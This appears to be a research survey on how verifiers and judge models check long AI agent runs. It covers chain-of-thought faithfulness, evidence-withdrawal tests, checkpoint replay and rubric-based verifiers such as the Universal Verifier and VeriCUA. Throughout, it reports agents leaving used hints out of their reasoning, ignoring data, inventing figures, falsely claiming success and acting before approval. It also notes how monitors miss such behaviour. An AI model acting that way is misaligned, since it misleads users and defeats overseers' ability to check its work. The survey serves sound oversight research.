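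According to a judge model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and parameter count was a poor predictor of it. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time.

These rates depend heavily on the method. A second classifier, which combined keywords with a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 83%. Young measured 75% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and changes to the model could explain the difference. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so leaving it out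 doesn't prove the rest of the text is false.

A verifier that reads only the agent's final message will miss most acknowledgements of a misleading hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that followed such a hint. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its visible answer, and in 11.8% it didn't mention the hint at all.

Young's hints were part of the question, but agents get much of their information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and then a question whose answer those preferences might affect. The same text arrived either in the user's message or as a tool result. When a model's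 answer matched the preference, a judge checked whether the model had written that it was tailoring its answer to that preference.

All 15 models wrote this less often when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also wrote it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when they read a summary. However, only about half of the answers matched the preference, so some matches may have been coincidences that the model had no reason to explain. Such coincidences could account for part of the gap if information from tools influences answers less. Even so, a model that does well at disclosing hints in the user's message may disclose less in agent work.

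Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and whether the Salar is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 99% of attempts and to the second in 63%. It compared hemispheres in one answer, but in another it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

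By their criteria, the share of pairs with unfaithful reasoning ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. They couldn't rule out that the order of the names changes which facts a model recalls. Either way, a verifier that read only one answer from each pair could easily have found the reasoning sound.

The strongest evidence in favour of written reasoning comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Most planted hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR gave Claude and Qwen models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer only as the length of a phrase plus 4,002. When a clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, the models almost always wrote out the steps. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only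 three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

This is a looser standard than Young's. If a model wrote that the numbers came to it in a dream but showed the calculation from clue to answer, METR would count the reasoning as faithful. METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge from the reasoning and the output whether a model had used a clue. o3 was right in 99.3% of the runs with a clue and raised a false alarm in 3.8% of those without one. It did nearly as well on the simplest clues, which models often failed to acknowledge. METR's result doesn't hold everywhere, though. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even when a model needs written reasoning to reach its answer.

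Written reasoning is therefore likely to reveal more about laborious steps than about simple influences. In the meeting run, the text can show a verifier much of how the agent added up the budget, but it may not reveal that the agent chose a hall because it came first in the search results. If the agent writes that it will pay the deposit before finance replies, the verifier should check that payment, but it has to check the log even if the agent mentions no such plan. Penalising a model in training for what it writes in its reasoning can also teach it to leave out those statements without changing its behaviour.

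### Why one run isn't enough

A more direct way to test an explanation is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-27B made a mistake about a short piece of code. It answered that a function called with the values 10 and 2 returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after an investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b". The misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

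Each investigation involved 5 to 15 experiments like this one and cost about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. When another model tried to predict the results of the experiments, it did no better with these tools than with the transcript alone. For now, reading a model's internals doesn't seem to be a good substitute for running the experiment.

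*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that analyse data. In one task, the agent had to say which of four genes researchers had used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human tendon. The answer was PECAM1. Zhang and Li deleted this gene from the data and ran the agent again. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks.

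In this run, the agent admitted that its answer didn't come from the data. Without such an admission, a verifier would have to infer the answer's source, and Zhang and Li prove that a single run isn't enough to determine it. Let E be the original data, τ the record of the agent's actions and their results, and a the answer. For any pair (τ, a), there are two agents that both produce (τ, a) on E but respond differently to some change in the data.

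The proof constructs two agents that take the same actions, see the same results and give the same answer on the original data. When the data are changed to support another option, one agent changes its answer and the other keeps it. A grader that sees only the run on the original data receives identical input for both agents, so it must give them the same score. This holds even if the grader also reads their written reasoning, because both agents can write the same text.

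In the meeting run, two agents might both read the venue's message, write that the hall is too small and start searching for another. If the message had instead confirmed that the hall held 50, one agent would have kept it and the other would have searched anyway. A verifier cannot tell these agents apart by reading the two runs.

The proposition is about what an agent would have done with other evidence, so a verifier can still check what the agent did. An agent that pays the deposit before getting finance's approval has broken the approval rule, whatever its reasons.

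The log can also sometimes prove that an answer did not come from the data. An agent that never opened the data file can't have taken its answer from there, and a grader can establish that from one run. Testing the agent by changing the evidence only works if the agent read something that the change would affect. A log that contains the right calculation makes it more likely that the agent relied on the result, but doesn't prove that it did.

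### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li test reliance by running the same agent on several versions of the data. They first choose a *reference statistic*, a calculation that identifies the answer the data support. For the tendon question, it is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. The gene with the largest difference is the answer.

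They then make three edited versions and recalculate the statistic on each to confirm that the edit worked:

| Version | Edit in the tendon example | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Shuffle the cells and genes and rename the samples | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | None |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 | PAX7 |

The agent must not be able to detect the edit in any other way. During development, one agent discovered a swap by finding an old file name stored inside a compressed file. Zhang and Li therefore put every version, including the original, through the same program, which removes such traces along with any summaries calculated before the edit. Each run starts in a fresh environment without web access.

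*Evidence-grounded accuracy*, or EGA, is the probability that the agent gives the correct answer and also responds to both changes in the evidence:

EGA = P[a(E) = c ∧ (a(E_w) ≠ a(E) ∨ flag(E_w)) ∧ a(E_r) = c′]

Here E_w is the data with the evidence withdrawn, E_r is the data with it reversed, c is the original correct answer, and c′ is the answer the reversed data support. The term flag(E_w) means the agent states that the data don't support an answer. The intact version serves as a check that answers don't change merely because the files look different, and it isn't part of the formula.

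On the tendon question, all 16 runs chose the correct answer, PECAM1, with the original data. After the deletion, all 16 still chose it, but three stated that the data didn't support an answer. When the evidence supported PAX7 instead, five runs chose PAX7, including those three. Accuracy is therefore 100%, and evidence-grounded accuracy is 3/16, or 19%.

The main experiment used 18 questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. The questions came from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies. The table shows the results for five models, with three runs per question on each version:

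| Model | Correct with the data | Correct without the data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the three Claude agents answered 95% of questions correctly with the data and 83% with only the question and some background, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Their answers on the intact version matched those on the original 98% of the time, the same rate as when they repeated a run on the original data. Most of the other changes in their answers were therefore due to the edits that changed the evidence, not to chance or altered formatting.

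When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the available marks. In 35% of these runs, they said the data were insufficient to answer the question, but even then they usually gave the original answer. When the evidence was reversed, they followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer after the evidence disappeared but didn't say that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure that requires the agent to flag the missing evidence, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

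### Hidden gene names and misled judges

The agents might have kept their answers because they couldn't analyse the data, or because they already had the biological knowledge. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. An agent could still find the gene most active in endothelial cells, but the code didn't reveal that this gene was PECAM1.

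The Claude agents' accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with the data fell only from 94% to 91%. The agents now followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs instead of 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. They could evidently analyse the data, but had often relied on what they already knew about the genes instead of the result.

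Neither the benchmark's own score nor the LLM judges rewarded agents for following the evidence. Zhang and Li compared pairs of runs on reversed data, where one run followed the evidence and the other didn't. The Claude Opus 5.5 judge scored the run that followed the evidence higher in only about 12% of pairs, and the GPT-5.6 Sol judge did so in about 10%. The test's design partly explains these low rates, because the judges had the original answer key and were not told that the data had changed.

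The judges' verdicts on withdrawn evidence are harder to excuse. For a question about gene activity in deep tooth decay, Zhang and Li removed all the samples from deeply decayed teeth. Three agents in different harnesses reported that these samples were missing, then gave the expected answer from general knowledge. The Opus judge gave each of them 7 out of 10, although the text it read included their reports of the missing samples.

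The judge gave these runs 3 out of 10 when the prompt specified that matching the key wasn't enough. With this prompt, the Opus judge also preferred the run that followed reversed evidence 83% of the time, and the GPT judge 73% of the time.

Giving the agents the option to say that the data were insufficient also helped. The Claude agents never chose it when the evidence was intact. When the evidence was missing, they chose it in 57% of runs, and marks for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. The option made little difference when the evidence was reversed, because the data then supported an answer.

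### What the 41% means

An agent can be right to keep its answer when the data change. The tendon question is about which gene the researchers used, and deleting PECAM1 from a file doesn't change what they did. A biologist might also reasonably suspect a labelling error if a familiar gene appeared in the wrong cells. Sonnet gave this explanation in one run with reversed evidence. In most runs that kept the original answer, however, the agent didn't mention any conflict, so users wouldn't have known that the data disagreed with the answer.

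Evidence-grounded accuracy therefore measures whether answers depend on the data, which matters most when the user wants to learn something new from the data. Company records are closer to this case than textbook biology is. An agent is unlikely to know a hall's current capacity from training, so it may follow the records more readily, just as the agents followed the data more readily when the gene names were hidden.

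Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions had an answer that could be checked against the data with a reference statistic, and Zhang and Li dropped four of these because the original data didn't support the official answer. With just 18 questions left, the 95% confidence interval for the share of reversals that Opus followed runs from 39% to 80%.

The questions also had fixed lists of options, so an agent could find the answer by ruling out the others. About a fifth of the Claude agents' correct runs fit this pattern: the agent kept its answer when the evidence was removed but changed it to match the evidence when that was reversed. Hiding the gene names didn't prevent this. Agents checked the three remaining genes, found that none fitted and chose the missing one.

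Scoring open numerical answers against the correct value can also hide whether an agent responded to changed evidence. In one of four synthetic genetics problems, the correct answer was 2.40 on the original data and −2.40 after Zhang and Li swapped the two groups of samples. Opus answered 1.87 and then −1.87. It followed the change exactly but scored zero both times because its answers were too far from the correct values. For open answers, comparing each new answer with the agent's own earlier one is more informative.

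A test of actions instead of answers gave similar results. In 43 SafeActBench cases, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable. Agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash became much less likely to act, but still acted in 47% to 53% of these runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, the log included a call to the tool that should have supplied the record. A verifier that checked only whether the agent had called the tool would have passed almost all of these 66 runs, so a verifier also needs to check what the tool returned.

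The main obstacle to using the method on long tasks is the labor and running time it requires. Zhang and Li built and checked every version by hand, and each version needs its own full runs. Three runs on each of four versions make 12 runs per question. The median run for the Claude agents on the original data took 30 seconds and five turns, and 12 runs of that length take six minutes. If a run takes three hours, one question needs 36 hours of running time.

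### Resuming a long run from a saved state

A developer can avoid rerunning the earlier steps by restarting from a snapshot taken just before the evidence arrives. In the meeting run, the harness would restore the state before step 60 and continue several times with each version of the venue's message. The original gives a capacity of 35, and an intact version rewords this. A withdrawn version leaves out the capacity, and a reversed one confirms that the hall holds 50. An agent that relies on the message should look for another hall after the original or intact version and keep Venue A after the withdrawn or reversed one.

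The developer can stop each continuation at step 70, by which point the agent has either started searching or kept the hall. Twenty continuations then take about 200 steps, fewer than one full run of 300, but they test only the immediate decision. To find out whether the message also affected the catering address, the developer has to let the agent run longer.

The developer also needs continuations with nothing changed, because an agent may behave differently the second time anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, provide a measure of this. They took 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop, with an average of 66 steps each, and asked other models to find a single action that would fix each one. To score a suggestion, they restored the state before the chosen step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They then did the same with the old action:

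effect = success rate with the change − success rate without it

Every original run had failed, but when the agent's original action was repeated at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this comparison, the suggested fixes would have been credited with successes that would have happened anyway.

Five continuations per version are enough to estimate an average over many runs, but too few to judge a single run. If the agent is about equally likely to search or not, the difference in search rate between two groups of five has a standard error of about 32 percentage points. With 30 in each group, it falls to about 13. To limit the number of continuations, *RESCUE* (2026), which tests warning systems for robots, starts with 4 and increases to 16 only when the result is close to its threshold.

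The comparison is unreliable if the restored state differs from the original. The saved files and the agent's context must come from the same moment. *SPROUT* (2026) ensures this by saving only after all of a turn's commands have finished, and it doesn't allow programs to keep running in the background. *RippleCP* (2026) restores files and the transcript in about ten seconds, but its checkpoints don't include running programs or open tool sessions. If the agent in the meeting run had been logged in to a booking site, the restart might log it out and cause it to change its plan.

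To catch such differences, Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action from the beginning and confirm that each result matches the original exactly. *StateGuard* (2026), which creates training examples for data agents, similarly discards any run that differs from the original before the intended change. These checks need an environment that behaves the same way every time. Repeating the actions would also resend the agent's emails to a real venue, so the developer has to simulate the venue as well as any websites.

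The saved state must also come from before the evidence had any influence. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the capacity of 50 listed on the website led the agent to choose Venue A at step 20. Restoring the state from just before step 60 and editing the website wouldn't test this, because the agent has already made the choice and may have copied the figure into its notes. The developer has to restart from before step 20, which means more of the run can vary for unrelated reasons.

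The changed evidence should also be consistent with the rest of the environment. If the venue's message confirms a capacity of 50 but a floor plan on its website shows 35 seats, a careful agent may notice the conflict and look for another hall. The developer might then wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the message.

Even a reliable comparison shows only how the agent tends to behave, not why it acted as it did in a particular run. Suppose the agent searches for another hall in 80% of continuations when the figure in the message is 35, and in 40% when it is 50. If reading 35 never makes a search less likely, then half ((0.8 − 0.4)/0.8) of the runs where the agent read 35 and searched are ones where it would not have searched if it had read 50, but the verifier can't tell whether the original run was one of them.

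## How a verifier reads a long run, and how verifiers are themselves tested

A verifier reading the meeting run for the first time has to find the venue's message among some 300 actions, their results and perhaps 300 screenshots, whereas a developer who restarts the run just before step 60 already knows that the message matters.

If the verifier reads everything at once, it can easily miss small errors among hundreds of ordinary steps, and the record may not fit in the model's context. If it reads only the end, it misses earlier changes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge for WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, receives only the last 30 screenshots by default when a run has too many, and never receives the list of actions. In the meeting run, those screenshots would start around step 271, long after the payment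 at step 80.

### How well judges label individual steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether language models can find the faulty steps in a run. Five models each attempted 200 tasks from four benchmarks covering question answering, web research, tool use and customer service. Human experts then labelled all 8,509 agent steps in the resulting 1,000 runs. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. For example, opening a valid web address that returns an error gets 0, while inventing a tool's result gets −1.

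Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could consult labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. When other annotators relabelled 100 runs without these suggestions, they matched 84.1% of the original labels, so the influence was probably modest.

Twenty models then judged the same runs. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with written reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and identified the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined most closely gave +1 too often and had particular trouble with neutral steps. The value of a search, for instance, may depend on whether the agent uses the results ten steps later.

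On the longest quarter of runs in each benchmark, the judges' accuracy in labelling steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and their accuracy in finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. False alarms help explain the larger drop. To identify the payment at step 80 as the first error, a judge must correctly accept the 79 steps before it. If it has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, it has a 20% chance of reaching step 80 without a false alarm, compared with an 83% chance of reaching step 10.

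These runs were short by the standards of current agent work. Failed customer-service runs, the longest group, averaged 15.8 agent steps. Newer judges may do better, but a 300-step run is much harder to judge.

### Reading a run in pieces

One remedy is to judge each part of the run separately. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), who work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, tested this in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* on 148 runs in which people had marked 841 errors. GPT-5.4 either read the whole record in one call or judged each model response and tool call separately, with additional checks across the run.

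When GPT-5.4 read the whole record of a run at once, only 29% of the errors it reported on research tasks were at places where people had marked one, and only 7% on the longer programming tasks. When it judged the record in pieces, these figures were 82% and 86%. With the whole record, it was much better at naming the kinds of error in a run than at locating them. It also couldn't process 23% of the programming runs this way because they exceeded its context window.

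This measure counts only the errors a judge reports, so a judge that reports one obvious error and misses ten others scores 100%. Some of the human labels were also inconsistent. When an agent repeatedly sent a malformed command to a tool, annotators marked the tool's response as the error in two steps and the agent's command in the next two.

Some errors are visible only when a verifier compares different parts of a run. In one run, an agent searched for two figures from a YouTube video, didn't find them and made them up. Checks on individual parts found the made-up figures and a malformed command, but only checks across the run found that the searches had returned nothing relevant and that the agent kept repeating failed calls. Similarly, a payment at step 80 and an approval at step 85 can each look correct on their own, even though the payment was made before it was approved.

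Splitting a run can also make a judge too lenient. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge that scored steps separately accepted 188 criteria that people had rejected, compared with 79 for a judge that read the whole run.

Another approach is to extract the evidence from every screenshot first and then judge the run from that shorter text. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that answer questions using live websites. The judge lists what each screenshot shows, matches the entries to the agent's claims and to the facts it needed to check, and then decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The table shows how often the same judge model agreed with people when given the runs in different forms.

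| What the judge received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted evidence | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| Downsampled version of the whole run | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Groups of eight screenshots | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Agreement with extracted evidence was as high for the longest runs as for the shortest. But extraction can lose details that the judge needs later. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted text left out what the photo showed, so the judge couldn't confirm the claim.

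### The Universal Verifier step by step

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues released in April 2026, combines several of these ideas. It takes the user's request and the recorded run, and works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the request alone, before it has seen the run. In earlier versions, one call wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
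2. The model scores the rubric from the agent's actions, without the screenshots.
3. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. This gives a table with a row for every screenshot and a column for every criterion, and the verifier keeps the few highest-rated screenshots in each column.
4. It extracts the evidence from these screenshots and drops any criterion whose condition wasn't met. For example, "report the price of a window seat" applies only if there is a flight.
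5. It scores the rubric again with the visual evidence, which overrides the agent's claims. A difference between the two scorings may reveal an invented claim.
6. It looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
7. It decides whether the user's goal was achieved, then lists the errors and the steps where they occurred.

For the criterion "the hall seats 40", the verifier should select in step 3 both the venue's website, from step 20 of the run, and the venue's message, from step 60, even though the run continues for another 240 steps. The rubric might still omit the rule about finance approval, because the verifier writes the rubric from the user's request. A developer would have to supply the company's rules as well.

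In one run, the second scoring caught an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement when the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. In another, the search for side effects found that the agent had put the product in the shopping cart when the user had asked only for a comparison of shipping options.

The verifier gives a process score and an outcome verdict. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

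process score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply

The outcome verdict is pass or fail. If a website requires a password that the agent was never given, the agent can earn a full process score by reporting the obstacle, but the outcome is still a fail because the user didn't get what they wanted.

Both results depend on the quality of the rubric. One user asked for a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers. An older rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without these invented requirements, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

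The method needs many model calls, including one for every screenshot. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took more than 60, but the verifier can make most of them in parallel.

### Charging an early error once

One agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two bands and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The Universal Verifier deducted points for the wrong choice but not for the lookup. The outcome still counted as a failure because the user got the wrong person's net worth.

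Rosset and colleagues grade each criterion by whether the agent acted reasonably given the information it had at that step. Otherwise, one mistake lowers the score again for every later criterion that depends on it. Suppose a rubric for the meeting run has five criteria worth two points each: the hall, the catering address, the invitation, the budget line and the dates. An agent that chooses an unsuitable hall and correctly copies its details everywhere would score 2 out of 10 if the verifier deducted points each time the hall appeared. An agent that chooses a good hall but makes four unrelated mistakes would get the same score, although a developer would need to fix different things. Deducting points for the unsuitable hall only once gives the first agent 8 out of 10.

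The agent still loses points for a new mistake. For example, if it reads at step 60 that the hall is too small and chooses another, but leaves the old address on the catering order, it has failed to act on information it had.

AgentProcessBench uses the opposite rule. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves to an independent part of the task. This identifies work that can't be relied on, while the Universal Verifier's rule identifies separate mistakes. Fan and colleagues tested their rule by having judges pick the best of eight runs. The rule improved the choices of two of the three judge models, raising one model's accuracy from 51% to 64%, but made the third's slightly worse. A verifier could mark the original mistake and also list the later steps that depend on it.

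### How much came from the newer model

The Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2, while the older WebVoyager judge ran on GPT-4o. To separate the effect of the design from that of the model, Rosset and colleagues also ran each on the other's model. The table shows results for outcome verdicts on 140 runs that Microsoft's experts had labelled. The false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that the verifier passed, and the false-fail rate is the share of successful runs that it failed.

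| Design | Model | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design. The agreement scores support this, since the design raises kappa by about 0.2 with either model, while the newer model, GPT-5.2, raises it by about 0.1. But GPT-5.2 accounts for most of the reduction in false passes. It lowers the false-pass rate by 35 percentage points with either design, while the Universal Verifier's design lowers it by 9. GPT-5.2 also raises the false-fail rate by 20 points, while the design lowers it by 12.

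WebJudge, another older judge, shows why the false-pass rate alone is a poor measure of a judge. Switching it from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 reduced its false-pass rate from 22% to 7%, but its kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33 because it rejected far more good runs.

Rosset and colleagues had also used the 140 runs to develop the verifier, so these results may be too favourable. They therefore hired outside annotators to label another 106 runs. On these, the verifier had a kappa of 0.58. Its false-pass rate was 8%, compared with 60% for the original WebVoyager judge and 40% for the original WebJudge. They conclude in the abstract that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

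However, the annotators gave the labels behind this result after seeing the verifier's verdict. Their earlier, blind labels give a kappa of only 0.39 with the verifier, compared with 0.57 between annotators. The verifier also failed 62% of the runs the annotators had originally passed. After reading its reasoning, they changed 34 outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier.

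Some of these changes were clearly right. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions, and an annotator had overlooked a cheaper one in the search results. But annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation, and the experiment can't distinguish such deference from real corrections.

A verifier with an 8% false-pass rate can still wrongly pass many runs when most runs fail. Based on the published figures, more than a third of the runs the verifier passed in the second set had final labels of failure.

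### Verifiers that inspect the environment

A screenshot may show an edited document without showing whether the agent saved it. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) can open the file and check. The researchers, from Google and the University of Hong Kong, gave it tools to read files, query databases and take new screenshots after the agent stops.

VeriCUA inspects the environment before it writes the rubric, to learn which applications are installed and where they store data. This need not conflict with Microsoft's rule of writing the rubric before seeing the run, because every mandatory requirement must come from the user's request, and the inspection only helps the verifier interpret that request and find evidence. When VeriCUA grades a recording, the risk of criteria tailored to the run is greater, because it reads the recorded steps before writing the rubric.

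The verifier chooses each check based on what is still unresolved. It labels evidence as *attested* if it comes from an observation of the state, such as a database query, and as *asserted* if it comes from the agent's own account. The verifier can use an asserted claim to decide where to look, but not to mark a requirement as met. This rule guards against the kind of confident success messages that misled the judges in Advani's study. When it has access to the machine, VeriCUA needs one attested finding from stored data to mark a requirement as met, and refutations from two separate checks to mark it as unmet. If it has neither, it can abstain.

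The table compares its false-pass rate with those of a judge that reads screenshots and a checking program that a model wrote for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash Preview, so the difference can't be due to one of them using a newer model.

| Environment | Screenshot judge | Model-written program | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
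| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

These rates count abstentions as fails, which automatically helps VeriCUA avoid false passes. It was still the most accurate of the three overall, and was right on 89% to 95% of the runs it decided. It rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of success. But it also marked some good runs as fails or abstained on them, and on OSWorld this happened to 29% of the good runs.

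Sun and colleagues treated the verdicts of the benchmarks' own graders as correct, although those graders also make mistakes. In a separate test on recordings, they sent suspected labelling errors to another model without revealing which source each verdict came from. That model agreed with VeriCUA in 63% of these cases.

Like any state check, inspecting the final environment can miss changes the agent later reversed. The verifier must also avoid changing the evidence, so VeriCUA uses a fixed list of read-only commands and confirms afterward that the files and databases it checked are unchanged.

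### Judging runs without a reference path

An agent might compare three halls in any order, and a verifier shouldn't need a separate answer key for each order. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called TRACE, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. This TRACE is unrelated to the conflict checker of the same name described earlier.

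The method stores each tool call in an *evidence bank* as a triple of tool, input and result. After step t, the bank is

E_t = {(a_1, i_1, o_1), ..., (a_t, i_t, o_t)}

where a is the tool, i the input and o the result. A language model uses the bank to make three judgements:

- *Efficiency* is the share of entries needed to derive the final answer, |E_min| / |E_n|. If four of ten results are enough, the score is 0.4. Kim and colleagues calculate it only for runs with a correct answer.
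- *Hallucination* is the share of steps where the agent's written reasoning doesn't follow from the evidence it had before that step.
- *Adaptivity* measures whether the agent tries a sensible alternative after a tool fails.

Efficiency depends on which results the answer needs, so the order in which the agent obtained them shouldn't affect the score. To test whether it did, Kim and colleagues took correct, efficient runs and rearranged their steps into other valid orders, all of which should have scored 100. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the scores averaged 98.7 with a standard deviation of 1.3. An earlier method, PIPA, averaged 77.3 with a standard deviation of 10.0, although it measures a related quality rather than efficiency itself.

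They also planted unnecessary steps, unsupported statements and tool failures in the runs. The evidence bank raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in finding unnecessary steps from 86% to 95%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's from 56% to 70%. It helped less with unsupported statements, with gains from almost nothing to 7 percentage points. It made GPT-4.1 slightly worse at judging responses to tool failures.

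The efficiency score can penalise a careful agent. If the agent confirms a hall's capacity by email after reading it on the website, one of the two results may count as unnecessary. The bank also keeps outdated results, such as the hall's original capacity, so it has the same weakness as the data faithfulness check.

### Comparing verifiers with people

The usual way to test a verifier is to compare its verdicts with human labels, but the simple rate of agreement can mislead. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested a program that detects whether agents verified their work. People answered "no" for 75 of the 81 runs they reviewed, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with them 93% of the time.

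Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The real program had a kappa of 0.29, compared with 0 for a program that always answered "no". Two human annotators also reached only 0.29 with each other, which suggests that the question itself was hard to answer from the record.

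Disagreement between people also limits what comparing a judge with human labels can show. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators labelled 931 runs by phone agents as success or failure. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on average before discussing their differences. If a judge matches the final labels 90% of the time, a careful person might side with the judge in some of the other cases.

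The change in the Universal Verifier's results shows why annotators should label runs before they see the verifier's verdict. *CUA-Universe* (2026) did this with 480 runs that its judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. People found 5 of the accepted runs only partly successful and 25 of the rejected ones fully successful. Weighted by how often the judge accepts runs in practice, agreement between the judge and people was 97%, with a kappa of 0.94, so judges can match people closely on some tasks.

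Checking programs also need this test, even though they always give the same verdict on the same state. In *SCALECUA* (2026), model-written programs agreed with experts on 82.5% of 160 runs. In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), verifiers that check the state at several points agreed with people on 84% of 400 runs, with a kappa of 0.64. Many disagreements arose because the verifiers covered only part of the task or couldn't access some of the state.

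A disagreement doesn't always mean the verifier is at fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts runs recorded as fails into genuine agent failures, grader errors, broken tasks and cases the evidence can't settle. Separating broken tasks matters because even a perfect grader would fail an agent asked to do something impossible.

### Judging the same work again

A verifier should also give identical work the same score. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave a judge three copies of one agent's output, and it scored them 0, 0.125 and 0.175. A checking program gave all three the same score. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services, and tested the company's own tasks and grading systems.

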